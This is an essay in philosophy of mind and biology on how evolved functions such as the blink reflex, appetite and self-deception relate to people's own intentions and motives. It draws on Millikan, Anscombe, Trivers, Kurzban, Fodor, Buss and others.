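# When evolved functions of behaviour conflict with a person's aims, and what this shows about attributing intentions

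## Selected functions, intentions, and how they come into conflict

Much of what people do comes from mechanisms that evolved because they had one effect, while the people themselves want a different one. For example, a patient at an eye clinic intends to keep her eye open for medicated drops, but she blinks as the dropper comes near and the drop lands on her eyelid. The blink reflex evolved because it keeps foreign matter out of the eye, and in this case it kept out the medicine she wanted.

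Nobody would say that the patient blinked intentionally. She intended to hold her eye open, and if the nurse asked why she blinked, she would say she couldn't help it. But the blink wasn't random, because it did what blinks evolved to do. Philosophers of mind and of biology disagree about how purposes like the blink's relate to purposes like the patient's. Some treat evolved functions as a guide to aims that people have but don't acknowledge. Others answer that a function by itself is never evidence of a motive. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that intentions are themselves one kind of selected purpose, while some philosophers think that attributing any purpose, to a person or to an eyelid, is a matter of interpretation.

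Millikan opened her book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) with a case of this kind, in which a person consciously tries not to blink and the reflex works against the attempt (recounted in Raiskums's 2005 review). In another review, Trakakis describes the common-sense view that the intention is a real purpose and the reflex has a purpose only by analogy or metaphor, then turns to Millikan's reply. The common-sense view is hard to judge without some account of what makes an effect a function.

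### What makes an effect a function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) gives the example of noses, which support glasses, though this is an accidental use and not their function. In a 1976 book, Larry Wright proposed two conditions for a function. For Z to be the function of X, X must be there because it does Z, and Z must result from X's being there. Thumping meets the second condition, since it results from having a heart, but fails the first, since hearts are not there because of the noise. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith finds the formula's simplicity its most striking feature, after a decade in which definitions of function had run to at least six lines.

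The present tense in "does" is a problem when a diseased heart cannot pump. The heart is not there because it pumps, yet pumping is still its function, which is why a doctor calls it diseased. Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that pointing to typical hearts, which do pump, leaves unexplained what puts the useless heart in the same category as the working ones. Typical items can also fail, as the typical mating display may well attract no mate.

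Her own definition depends on an item's history. The patient's ancestors had a blink reflex that closed the lid when something came near the eye. Sometimes this kept grit out, which helped them survive and have offspring, who inherited the genes that build the reflex. The patient therefore has the reflex partly because earlier reflexes of the same kind kept things out of eyes, and keeping things out is its selected function. More generally, an item has a function F if it is a copy of earlier items, if those items performed F partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they performed F. Millikan calls this a "proper function".

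Millikan adds a clause for new items, which have no ancestors. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she illustrates it with the chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism that rearranges pigment to match the surroundings. The mechanism's function is to hide the animal, so each colouring it produces has the derived function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has worn that exact pattern before. Millikan needs the clause for human desires, which can be as novel as the desire to climb Mount Everest backward.

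Lecturers sometimes present Millikan's definition as Wright's formula with the history added, as DeLancey does in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*. Millikan denies that the two analyses overlap. Wright said that his "because" does not reduce to a claim about what things like X have done before, whereas Millikan's definition centres on such a claim.

On the historical definition, an item can have a function that it rarely performs or does not perform now. Millikan notes that the blink reflex may fire uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out, and that it needed to succeed in only a small but critical share of cases for selection to preserve it. Most small animals with protective colouring get eaten anyway. A function is therefore not what an item usually does. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan rules out this statistical reading and also the evaluative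 one, on which a function is what an item ought to do in a sense that carries praise or blame.

Millikan objects to defining a thing's function, without reference to its history, as what it would do under normal conditions. She argues that nobody can say which conditions are normal without going back to the past. Being under water, for example, is normal for a shark but fatal for a mouse. Normal conditions can't be defined as average ones either, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be exploding, yet the survivor's functions would surely be the same as before. This is a good argument against defining purposes by present dispositions, but it does not work against Robert Cummins's causal-role account. That account needs no history because it equates a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, and it accepts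 that a heart unable to pump lacks that function.

Functions also determine which of the many true descriptions of a movement matter to biology. When an animal blinks, its lids cover its eyes, and its lashes move away from its eyebrows and point towards its toes. Of these effects, only covering the eyes has kept out sand, so researchers who study behaviour describe the movement as covering the eyes. The example comes from Millikan's 1990s essay *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*.

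Like natural selection, learning by reward preserves behaviours because of their effects, and so gives them functions. Suppose a friend smiles whenever a man blinks, and the smiles lead him to blink more. His blinking then has a new purpose, in Millikan's sense, which is to make the friend smile, even if he never thinks of this purpose consciously or unconsciously. Customs work in a similar way. People copy greetings, fashions and forms of words, and the ones whose effects encourage further copying persist, even if the people copying them don't know what those effects are. These processes too can preserve a behaviour that rarely succeeds. A child who pesters his parents for sweets keeps doing so even if they seldom give in.

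### Intentions and motives

An intention, unlike a reflex, represents an outcome or an action. It also settles the person on that outcome or action and guides behaviour towards it. Wanting does not settle the person in this way, so the patient may badly want to shut her eye while intending to keep it open. Millikan suggests that intentions probably both direct action and describe the person's own future, so that the person can plan around it. For example, the patient who intends to hold her eye open can tell the nurse to go ahead.

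The content of an intention is what it represents, which in her case is that the eye stays open. The reflex has a function but no such content. As Millikan observes, neither the eye nor its owner has to think of keeping out sand in order to blink. Theories differ on where an intention's content comes from.

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application", meaning the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The patient can say that she blinked because the dropper startled her, but that gives the cause of her blink and not a consideration in favour of blinking, so Anscombe's question does not apply. Anscombe's own example is a person who knocked a cup off a table because something startled him. The question also does not apply to a person who was unaware of doing the thing, as the Routledge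 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains.

Having a poor answer is different from refusing the question. Anscombe allows that an action can still be intentional when the person answers "for no particular reason", or even "I don't know why I did it". *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) gives the example of people who run for a departing bus but could not say whether they meant to reach it in time or to let the driver see them running. They were plainly trying to catch the bus. Butterfill counts their running as purposive action, distinct from reflexes and learnt responses to stimuli, even though they may be unaware of their reasons.

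Anscombe did not think that calling an action intentional refers to an extra feature present at the time. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, describes her approach as "strikingly social" because it begins with a question people ask one another. So her test and the definition of an intention as an inner state do not form a single theory, but they agree about the blink. The test is useful because we can apply it without knowing anything about a person's inner state.

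An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe imagines a man at a pump who, by moving his arm up and down, pumps water into a house and so poisons the people who live there. All three descriptions may be true of him, but if he does not know about the poison, he is intentionally pumping and not intentionally poisoning anyone. She adds that a man cannot be doing one thing in order that another should happen if he accepts that the first will not bring about the second. A woman who eats a slice of cake for the taste might be delighted to hear that it will add nothing to her stores of energy. She was therefore not eating it in order to store energy, even if that is the function of her appetite.

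A motive is a desire or emotion that moves a person to act, whether or not the person notices it. Motives cover more than intentions, because a motive need not involve a future outcome that the person is working towards. For example, a man who kills his brother's killer acts from revenge, and a woman may help a neighbour out of friendship. Both examples come from Anscombe, who would have objected to the word "moves" because she held that a motive is not a cause. Her view is hard to adopt in the debate about evolved functions, because the claim that selection shaped people's desires is partly a claim about what causes their behaviour.

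Unlike a reflex, a motive has both a selected function and a content, and the two need not match. The content of a craving for sweet food is sweet food, but its function, on the usual evolutionary explanation, is to get energy into the body. Much of the difficulty in the later arguments arises because it is easy to mistake a desire's function for its content.

### Levels of explanation

The patient blinks because the dropper came too close and set off the reflex. Biologists and philosophers call this a proximate explanation, since it cites mechanisms at work in her now. An ultimate explanation cites the reason selection favoured those mechanisms, which in this case is that blinking protected her ancestors' eyes from grit. The two explanations cannot conflict, as Millikan argues in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, because evolutionary history concerns why an organism has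 its traits and physiology concerns how the traits work. The conflict at the eye clinic is between outcomes, since the reflex does its job by shutting the lid and the patient gets what she intends only if the lid stays open.

The distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels is separate from the one between proximate and ultimate explanations. Beliefs, intentions and motives belong to the patient as a whole, at the personal level, while the workings of her eyelid and the nerves that control it are subpersonal. Her fear of the dropper and the contraction of a muscle are both proximate causes, but only the fear is at the personal level. One can ask for an ultimate explanation of a fear as well as of a reflex.

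Millikan and Smith (2020) disagree about how much the levels matter. Millikan maintains that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological and intentional purposes. In *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, Smith argues that a person's intentions are purposeful at the proximate level, while the neural mechanisms behind them are purposeful at the ultimate level, so the intentions do not reduce to the mechanisms.

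### From divergence to conflict

A selected function diverges from a person's aims when it is not among them, as is the case for most functions. For example, skin flushes in the heat to get rid of warmth, but the person seldom has any view about this. Learning about a function does not by itself remove the divergence. DeLancey remarks that a person's preference for sweet things may stay the same whether or not they know why people evolved it.

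A function conflicts with an aim when fulfilling the function would defeat the aim. The blink reflex protects a person's eyes on a windy beach, but it gets in the way when they are trying to put in eye drops. The reflex and its function are the same in both cases, and only the person's aim differs. A conflict is therefore not a sign of malfunction, and we cannot predict where conflicts will arise from biology alone.

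They arise with many things besides reflexes.

| Conflict | Example | Selected function | The person's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex against intention | A patient blinks at an eye drop | Keeping foreign matter out of the eye | Getting the drop into the eye |
| Appetite against plan | A dieter eats a slice of cake | Taking in energy | Losing weight |
| A motive's function against what the motive is about | A couple who desire each other use contraception | Producing offspring | Sex, without a pregnancy |
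| Old habit against new aim | A man who has resolved to read for an hour reaches for his buzzing phone | Getting messages, which rewarded the reaching before | Reading without interruption |
| Custom against its followers' purposes | A liar makes a false statement | Giving hearers true beliefs | Giving this hearer a false one |

Millikan includes lying among these examples because statements, like reflexes, have a history that explains why they persist. Hearers keep believing what people tell them because they have often enough acquired true beliefs that way, and speakers keep making statements because hearers believe them. Producing true beliefs is therefore a function of the ordinary statement-making form of a sentence. A liar relies on the trust that this history has built up, and succeeds only if the sentence fails to perform that function.

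The liar and the couple achieve their aims but the patient does not, so when a function and an aim conflict, either can prevail.

Anscombe's question also applies differently across the rows. The patient can refuse it, but the dieter can't, or at least not as easily. Asked why he ate the cake, the dieter may say that it looked good, but he would not mention energy. That it looked good is a reason for eating it, even though doing so went against his plan. He ate intentionally, and the appetite behind his eating was his own, not merely a process in one of his parts. The man with the phone falls somewhere between them, because he may have reached for it before he noticed, or he may have wanted to know who was writing.

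It is easy to avoid attributing the blink's function to the patient as an intention, because nothing in his mind corresponds to it. But the function of an appetite or desire does correspond to something in the person's mind, and he acts on it knowingly, often against a plan he would sincerely say he had. When the function conflicts with his stated aim, what may we say he was trying to do?

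## The view that behaviour serves hidden aims the person does not avow

When a person's actions keep defeating the aim he professes and serving another, people usually conclude that the other aim is the real one. Suppose Jones shreds files at night, picking only those that prove his guilt, and says he was making confetti. His colleagues will say he was destroying evidence, whether or not he agrees. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gives this example in *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998). He thought that evolutionary psychologists reason about everybody as the colleagues reason about Jones, but with much less evidence.

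Unlike Jones, who is lying, the dieter who eats the cake is sincere when he says he wants to lose weight. Writers who look for hidden aims think such sincerity is weaker evidence of a person's motives than it seems. People can be wrong about their own motives, and evolutionary theory may help identify which ones they are likely to be wrong about. On this view, a conflict between a behaviour's selected function and a person's explicit aim is a clue to a hidden aim. If the dieter keeps fulfilling the function at the expense of his explicit aim, perhaps he wants something close to the function without knowing it.

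### Unconscious goals in evolutionary writing

Evolutionary writers differ in what they attribute to the person, and their wording often leaves this unclear. The zoologist Richard Alexander suggested in the 1970s that selection had probably worked against people becoming conscious of how selfish their motives are. He thought that people's interests are ultimately reproductive and that people evolved not to see this. But someone can have an interest in something without wanting it, as a baby has an interest in getting enough vitamin D but no desire for it. In the 1990s the sociologist Christopher Badcock, who tried to combine Darwin's ideas with Freud's, made a claim more clearly about the mind. He treated the id, Freud's name for the unconscious source of a person's drives, as the part of the mind that acts for the genes.

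The philosopher David Buller collected further examples in order to criticise them, and Ed Hagen replied from the evolutionary side in *Response to Buller*. One example comes from the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, who wrote in 1989 that people's conscious and unconscious goals are presumably linked to activities that tended to raise their ancestors' fitness. One such goal, he wrote, was attracting mates who are likely to enhance one's own genetic fitness. A woman might have that goal just by wanting a healthy, dependable man, if such men do improve her reproductive prospects. Or she might unconsciously want him as a means to improving them. Barkow's words fit both readings, but she has a hidden aim only on the second.

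Randolph Nesse and Alan Lloyd (1992) were vaguer. They found Freud's emphasis on sex "remarkably congruent" with the importance of reproductive success to human motivation, which could refer to how our motives evolved or to what we are motivated to get.

In research on sperm competition, Robin Baker and Mark Bellis (1995) reported that women were more likely to have sex outside their main relationship around ovulation than at other times. Buller took them to mean that such a woman has an unconscious motive to obtain sperm with better genes than her partner's, and that her desire for the other man is merely how this motive appears to her. But the sentence he quotes says only that unconscious programming is probably a better indicator of "adaptive function" than conscious rationalisation is, which could be true whether or not the woman has such a goal. Hagen concedes that Baker and Bellis's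 remarks were wrong, but considers the remarks peripheral to their results. He thinks that evolutionary writers, himself included, use the word "unconscious" as an awkward way of setting aside the question of intent. An ovulating woman may feel drawn to the best-looking man she can find without intending to get the best genes. If Hagen is right, calling this an "unconscious goal" was misleading, because getting the best genes was not the woman's goal.

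Read literally, these passages make claims that range from strong to modest. The strongest is that people unconsciously desire reproductive success. Hardly anyone defends it in those words, and the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson wrote in 1988 that nobody imagines fitness to be a goal "in any direct sense". It is also hard to reconcile with the couple who use contraception. They may use it reliably for twenty years, but even an unconscious desire for offspring should occasionally interfere.

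The modest version of this view is that people have ordinary motives, such as wanting status or to look generous, that they don't notice or would deny. Most of us, for example, know someone who is jealous and doesn't realise it.

A claim about the evolved function of a behaviour can easily turn into a claim about what the person wants. Freud explained a small boy's hostility to his father as sexual jealousy over his mother. Daly and Wilson proposed instead, in Buller's summary, that the boy desires to postpone the arrival of a brother or sister who would compete for his parents' care. But a three-year-old who doesn't know where babies come from can hardly come between his parents in order to prevent one. It seems more likely that he wants his mother's attention, and that wanting it has the function of delaying a rival. If so, the hypothesis presents the function of his desire as the thing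 he desires.

### Why selection might hide a motive

The modest claim needs an explanation of why people would fail to notice their own motives. The biologist Robert Trivers offered one in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker says the sentence may have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences.

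Trivers begins from the fact that deceiving others is often advantageous. If a village prefers leaders who care about its welfare, a man who wants to lead it mainly for the prestige gains by saying that he cares. His neighbours gain by being able to tell when a candidate is pretending, so selection favours people who are good at spotting deceit. This makes conscious deceit risky, because a man who knows he is pretending may give himself away by hesitating or sounding strained. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that lying takes mental effort, since the liar has to keep track of both the truth and his story. A candidate who believes that he cares only about the village avoids both problems. Trivers concludes that selection should favour a degree of self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious" so that they don't show.

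The argument depends heavily on the claim that liars risk being detected. In experiments, people are poor at telling lies from truth. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review found an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. If liars so rarely give themselves away, there is little for self-deception to prevent. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments mostly use trivial lies told to strangers who can't ask questions, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well and could punish them. This reply is reasonable, but it means the laboratory figures don't support the argument either.

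Pinker limits the theory by pointing out that false beliefs also do harm. Psychologists often say that people deceive themselves to stay motivated. Pinker gives the example of a risky venture that is worth trying despite having only a 35% chance of success. A person who acts only when he thinks his chances are above 50% would have to be deluded into trying it, for example by believing that his chances are 70%. But a person who acts whenever he thinks his chances are above 30% would take the same risk with an accurate belief. Selection should favour the second person, because an inflated belief will distort every other decision that draws on it.

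Listeners respond to how confident a person seems, and he may seem more confident if he really is. So Trivers's theory should apply mainly where there is somebody to persuade, and it predicts that people will overrate themselves more in those situations.

### Experiments on persuasion

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested this prediction with an intelligence test. After the test, they told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others, who acted as employers in interviews, that they had done well. The control group had no such opportunity and heard nothing about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to have scored among the top two in a randomly selected group.

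The experimenters rewarded these reports in a way that discouraged exaggeration. Each participant named the probability at which she would be indifferent between a lottery with that chance of a prize and a bet that paid the same prize if she was in the top two. In the usual form of this procedure, the experimenter then draws a probability at random. If it is higher than the figure she named, she plays a lottery with the drawn chance of winning; if it is lower, she gets the bet. Suppose she thinks her chance of being in the top two is 50% but says 70%, and the draw is 60%. She gets the bet, which she thinks has a 50% chance of winning, when an honest answer would have given her a 60% chance. So a participant who names a high figure probably believes it.

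Participants who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident than the control group, by 50% according to Schwardmann and van der Weele's 2016 working paper. This is a relative difference in overconfidence, not a gap of 50 percentage points in how the two groups rated their chances.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Confident people might be persuasive simply because they are more able, so the experimenters gave participants partly random feedback, which raised some people's confidence and lowered others' by chance. Higher confidence made participants more persuasive in the face-to-face interviews that followed.

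Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, found the same two effects in a separate experiment. Participants who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more than participants whose goal was to be accurate, and the added confidence made them more persuasive. In an article about the work, Soldà also cites an experiment by Gary Charness and co-authors, in which people were more likely to state high confidence when this would deter a competitor from entering a tournament. That result is weaker evidence for Trivers's theory, because a person can bluff a competitor without fooling himself.

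These experiments may reveal only a biased belief, not a hidden motive. Van der Weele and Schwardmann write in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser* that people "self-deceive into higher confidence". Pinker points out that an inaccurate thermostat is not deceiving itself. For self-deception, he argues, a mind must contain both an accurate and an inaccurate representation, and the part with the accurate one must control what reaches the other. The published design described here does not test whether participants also hold an accurate estimate of themselves, so they may simply have come to think too well of themselves.

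Even if participants held a more accurate opinion of their scores without knowing it, they knew their motive, which was to earn money by impressing the employers. They presumably didn't notice that this motive had raised their estimates of their own scores. Trivers's sentence mentions both facts and motives, but these experiments bear only on facts.

Soldà and colleagues also found that when participants could gather information about how well they had done, they searched in a way that made positive feedback more likely. This comes closer to a motive, because choosing where to look is something a person does. A participant would probably have said she was finding out her score, but her choices suggest that she also wanted to hear good news. She might not acknowledge that motive, although it is an ordinary one and has nothing to do with wanting offspring.

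### Press secretaries and elephants

The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban extended Trivers's idea from beliefs to the mind's general organisation. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011), he argued that the mind is a collection of specialised systems, or modules, which often don't share information. He compared the systems that we use to explain ourselves to a government's press secretary, who has to present the government in a good light and can deny an embarrassing story more convincingly if nobody has told him it is true. Kurzban thought these systems may likewise do their job better without certain information about why we act.

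Kurzban's account removes the puzzle of how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived in self-deception, because nobody has to knowingly lie to himself. If a man gives to charity partly to impress his colleagues, but says he gave because the cause is good, his answer is sincere on this account, because the information about his colleagues affected what he did but never reached the system that answers questions.

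Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson applied similar ideas to social institutions in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). The elephant is the selfish side of our motives, which they think we avoid looking at. They begin with the motive people profess and look for behaviour that it explains badly. For instance, donors say they want to help those in need, yet few find out how much good a charity does, and people give more when others are watching. Simler and Hanson infer that donors also want to be seen as generous. They give comparable accounts of medicine, education, religion and politics, where the hidden motives include showing that we care, that we are capable and that we are loyal to a group.

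This is the best case for treating a conflict as evidence of an unavowed aim. People are known to have the proposed motives, Trivers's argument gives a reason why they might not notice them, and the behaviour departs from the professed aim in the direction that the hidden motive predicts. But there are rival explanations. A donor who never checks what a charity does may be lazy or may trust it. Even people who give more in company might do so because they do not want to seem mean, which is different from wanting to impress. Each rival explanation would also have to account for the rest of the pattern, and Simler and Hanson's case is strongest where a single motive explains several oddities.

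### Whose motive is it?

Fodor's 1998 review of books by Pinker and Henry Plotkin criticised the stronger claims. He called their approach psychological Darwinism and described it as "a kind of conspiracy theory", because it explains what people do by an interest they don't acknowledge. In an ordinary conspiracy, someone has the interest and lies about it. In Freud's theory, the person is sincere and the impulse belongs to his id. In the Darwinian version, as Fodor describes it, your concern for your child is a plot by your genes to spread themselves, and you are not one of the plotters. Fodor later used the term "unattached motives" for motives that are supposed to explain what a person does even though the person doesn't have them, consciously or otherwise.

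Fodor also thought that the evidence for these hidden aims rests on a fallacy. A psychologist observes some behaviour, notes that it would be reasonable for someone who wanted to spread his genes, and concludes that this is what the person wants. But the same behaviour would also be reasonable given other wants. If Jones carries an umbrella, he may want to keep dry, or he may be returning it to its owner. A parent who looks after her children may be trying to spread her genes, or she may simply care about her children. Fodor saw no reason to look for a further motive behind that care. Not every motive can be a means to something else, he argued, so people must care about some things for their own sake, and children are a likely candidate.

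Fodor added that decisive evidence for a further motive is "vanishingly rare", since an interest in the behaviour itself would always explain it equally well. This goes too far, because by the same reasoning Jones might have shredded the files because he enjoys shredding. We reject that explanation because it doesn't account for which files he chose or when he shredded them. Fodor's point does count against inferring a motive from one kind of behaviour, however well the motive fits it.

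Fodor quotes Pinker's answer from *How the Mind Works* (1997), the book under review. Most people, like other animals, neither know nor care about genetics. They can't help loving their children, but they have no wish, conscious or unconscious, to spread their genes. Pinker wrote that only "the metaphorical motives of the genes" are selfish. The gene's-eye account is the ultimate explanation of parental love, and that love is the proximate cause of what parents do. Fodor's conspiracy appears only if we mistake the ultimate explanation for somebody's motive.

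That mistake is easy to make, since the word "because" can introduce either kind of explanation. When Fodor's review came out, a reader, Adrian Bowyer, wrote to the *London Review of Books* that "We love our children because they are the carriers of our genes." This is roughly right as an account of how parental love evolved, and Fodor did not need to deny it to make his point. But it is false as an account of what parents love their children for, since adoptive parents love children who do not carry their genes. Pinker's own wording can cause the same confusion. In a passage on friendship that Fodor also quotes, Pinker writes that you value a friend because he would have a selfish stake in getting you out of trouble. Fodor took this as a claim that friendship is really prudence, and the sentence can easily be read that way.

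Fodor thought that Pinker could not consistently give this answer. If genes only build brains that love their kin, then the theory is only that such love is innate, which Fodor already accepted. The theory becomes Darwinian by adding that this love is an adaptation for spreading genes. Fodor thought that this addition brought back the picture of human nature that Pinker was trying to avoid.

But saying what a trait is for does not attribute a motive to anyone. The claim that blinking is for keeping grit out of the eye concerns the history of the reflex, not just whether it is innate. Likewise, a theory of the selected function of parental love can help explain why people generally care more for their own children than for their neighbours', which the claim that such love is innate does not explain. So Pinker's answer succeeds, and Darwinism does not reduce to the view that some mental traits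 are inborn.

Pinker defends evolutionary psychology against Fodor by agreeing that the parent doesn't have the motive. His defence therefore gives no support to those who infer hidden aims from evolved functions, such as an unconscious desire for reproductive success or for a lover's superior genes. It doesn't affect the modest claim, since a wish to impress one's colleagues is a proximate cause of behaviour and is the person's own motive.

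### A mind with nobody in charge

In 2011 Fodor reviewed Kurzban's book in the London Review of Books, and this time his objection also threatened the modest claim. Fodor argued that if the mind is only a bundle of modules, its beliefs and motives belong to nobody. Kurzban says that, strictly speaking, modules rather than people "believe" things, and that the press secretary announces views which are no one's. Hypocrisy requires a single person who professes one aim and has another, so on that account it is hard to see how anyone could be a hypocrite, despite the book's title.

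Fodor held that the mind needs an "executive", a part that draws conclusions from beliefs wherever they come from. His main reason was that people usually combine their beliefs. Someone who knows that the shop shuts at six, and that it is now ten past six, will not set out for it. We couldn't explain this if each belief sat in a separate module that didn't communicate with the other. Without an executive, Fodor said, we can't explain why people's inferences are so often rational, and therefore why their behaviour is coherent enough to succeed. He also complained that Kurzban would need a module for every preference, so that wanting coffee and wanting coffee in the morning would require two.

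The best answer is that specialised systems need not be sealed off from one another. Pinker had made this point against an earlier book of Fodor's in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005). He compares mental systems to the organs of the body, which have different functions but are closely connected. For example, a system that identifies a person's relatives may affect sexual attraction, so that people don't usually desire their siblings. He also didn't think that there must be a huge number of these systems. His own theory had about two dozen emotions and faculties of reasoning, and it didn't include preferences for coffee at particular hours. Kurzban himself had defended a broader notion of a module than Fodor's in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), written with H. Clark Barrett. On their view, a module is any system specialised for a function, and it may share a good deal of information with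 other systems.

If the systems are connected in this way, then together they can account for much of the inference that Fodor assigned to an executive, and the person who has the beliefs and motives is all of these systems together. Pinker did not claim to have a complete theory of how this works, and admitted that common sense remains poorly understood. But Fodor's executive doesn't explain common sense either, because saying that a part of the mind draws the right conclusions from everything a person believes only names the ability that needed explaining.

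This answer is in some tension with the idea of a press secretary, because the more freely information flows between the parts of a mind, the harder it is for a motive to stay hidden. Kurzban's account requires a mind connected enough to belong to one person but divided enough for that person to be wrong about why he acts. A mind can be both, because a motive may be cut off from what a person says about himself and still be informed by nearly everything else he knows.

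A man may want status and sincerely deny it. At a conference dinner he takes the seat next to the most powerful person in the room. He remembers for years who failed to invite him to a meeting, and he loses touch with a friend soon after the friend loses an important job. All this depends on his beliefs about who matters, who saw him and what they are likely to think, and his behaviour changes when those beliefs change. The blink reflex uses none of a person's beliefs, which is part of why we don't treat its function as the person's aim. The man's desire for status works like his other desires, except that he doesn't mention it when he explains himself. So there is good reason to call it his, and someone who had never heard of natural selection could reach the same conclusion by watching him.

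## The view that a function is never evidence of a motive by itself

Some of the firmest objections to inferring people's motives from evolved functions have come from evolutionists. In 1973, two years before E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* made evolutionary explanations of social behaviour famous, the biologist Michael Ghiselin complained in *Science* that "motives have been confused with functions". Other writers have repeated the complaint ever since.

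On this view, the evolved function of a behaviour is never, by itself, evidence of what the person wants. The man at the conference dinner may well want status, but the evidence for this is how he behaves. If status helped his ancestors to have children, that may explain why people tend to want it, but it isn't another observation of him.

### Executing adaptations

In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons discussed a husband who is furious because his wife has been unfaithful. The man's anger is real, and it is about the affair. Symons thought it would be wrong to infer that he only imagines he is angry about it and is "really" promoting the survival of his genes.

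An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured because of some effect. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that calling something an adaptation makes a claim about the past. One of his examples is Margie Profet's hypothesis that sickness in early pregnancy protects the embryo by making the bitter and pungent smells of possible toxins revolting. If Profet is right, ancestral women who felt this way had more surviving children because fewer toxins reached their embryos. The hypothesis does not concern what a pregnant woman has in mind when she pushes away a cup of coffee, and she may not even know yet that she is pregnant.

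A claim about why a trait evolved also doesn't imply that the trait is useful now. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day for a twelve-hour supply. Smoking ruined their health. Men who smoked also tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. A researcher who expects behaviour to maximise reproduction has to look for a hidden advantage in this. Symons expected none, and thought the drugs' effects were more useful for learning how the brain's evolved mechanisms work.

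In *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1995) put the general point in a sentence that became a slogan: "Organisms are adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers." Fitness roughly means success in reproducing. An organism executes an adaptation when it responds to circumstances as its evolved mechanisms make it respond, whatever the effect on its fitness, as the clinic patient does when she blinks at the eye drop.

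Cosmides and Tooby also object to careless talk of a person's "fitness interests". Self-interest usually refers to what someone wants, whereas a fitness interest is whatever outcome would best spread a given set of genes. They add that a person can't have just one fitness interest, because different genes in the same body may spread best under different conditions. For example, children inherit mitochondrial genes from their mothers, so daughters can normally pass those genes on but sons can't. Badcock, who proposed that the id acts for the genes, would therefore have to say which genes he meant.

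Slogans of this kind state the official subject of evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) describe its first long-term goal as a map of human nature, meaning tested models of people's evolved adaptations. Such a map need not include any goals that people don't know they have. In *Homicide* (1988), Daly and Wilson treat the ordinary social motives behind murder as products of natural selection, and they write that evolutionary psychology "is not a theory of motivation". In their view it offers ultimate explanations, which complement explanations by motives. Daly later titled a commentary "Natural selection doesn't have goals, but it's the reason organisms do".

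### The sociobiological fallacy

In 1995 the psychologist David Buss gave the name "sociobiological fallacy" to the mistake these writers were warning against, which is to confuse a theory of a mechanism's origins with a theory of what the mechanism is like. He had in mind inclusive-fitness theory, which counts an individual's reproductive success through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its effects on the offspring of relatives. This theory may explain why people have the desires they do, but it doesn't follow that any of those desires is a desire for inclusive fitness.

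Smoke alarms provide a comparison. They are common because they save lives, but nothing in an alarm represents lives. An alarm responds to particles in the air, which is why burning toast sets it off.

Buss also pointed out that people don't behave as though they wanted to maximise their fitness. If men had that goal, he asked, why aren't they all lining up to donate to sperm banks? And why do some people decide to have no children?

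Hagen offers another reason for calling this a fallacy. An organism's fitness depends on what happens to its descendants, so nobody can calculate it in the present, and Hagen concludes that nobody can maximise it either. This reason is weaker than Buss's. An investor can aim for the highest return over thirty years even though nobody can calculate today which shares will provide it. But Hagen's point helps explain why selection would produce desires for more immediate things, such as food and company, which people can recognise when they find them.

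In *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, Buller (1999) argues that some evolutionary psychologists still infer motives from functions. He accepts that evolutionary psychologists do not attribute to people a desire for inclusive fitness as such. But they divide reproductive success into component problems, such as defeating rivals or finding a mate with good genes, and some then write as if people unconsciously wanted to solve those problems. Buller considers these motives unfounded too.

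Neither Buller nor Hagen defends inferring motives from functions. Hagen, who replied to Buller's paper almost line by line, calls its argument against the inference "largely correct" and adds that prominent evolutionists have made the mistake, apparently including W. D. Hamilton, who developed the theory of inclusive fitness. But Hagen denies that the mistake is common or important in the field, and says that evolutionary psychologists had published Buller's conclusions long before Buller did. Buller quotes perhaps half a dozen writers, which is enough to show that the mistake occurs but not how often.

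### Two kinds of unconscious state

Buller distinguished two senses in which much of the mind is unconscious, and objected to evolutionary claims about only one of them.

Suppose Pat becomes short-tempered whenever Kim flirts with Leslie. Friends may decide that Pat is jealous, however sincerely Pat denies it. They are attributing an unconscious motive of the same kind that people have consciously. Buller calls such motives the personal unconscious. If Pat comes to agree with the friends, Pat has to admit having been wrong about what caused the short temper.

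What Buller calls the subpersonal unconscious is different. When Pat sees how close Kim is standing to Leslie, Pat's visual system estimates the distance partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Pat is unaware of those differences and can't use them in thinking about anything else. Learning about them would not change Pat's mind about anyone's motives. Similarly, a scientist who links a rise in a woman's sexual desire to her oestrogen level explains a desire she already knew about and does not attribute a second one to her.

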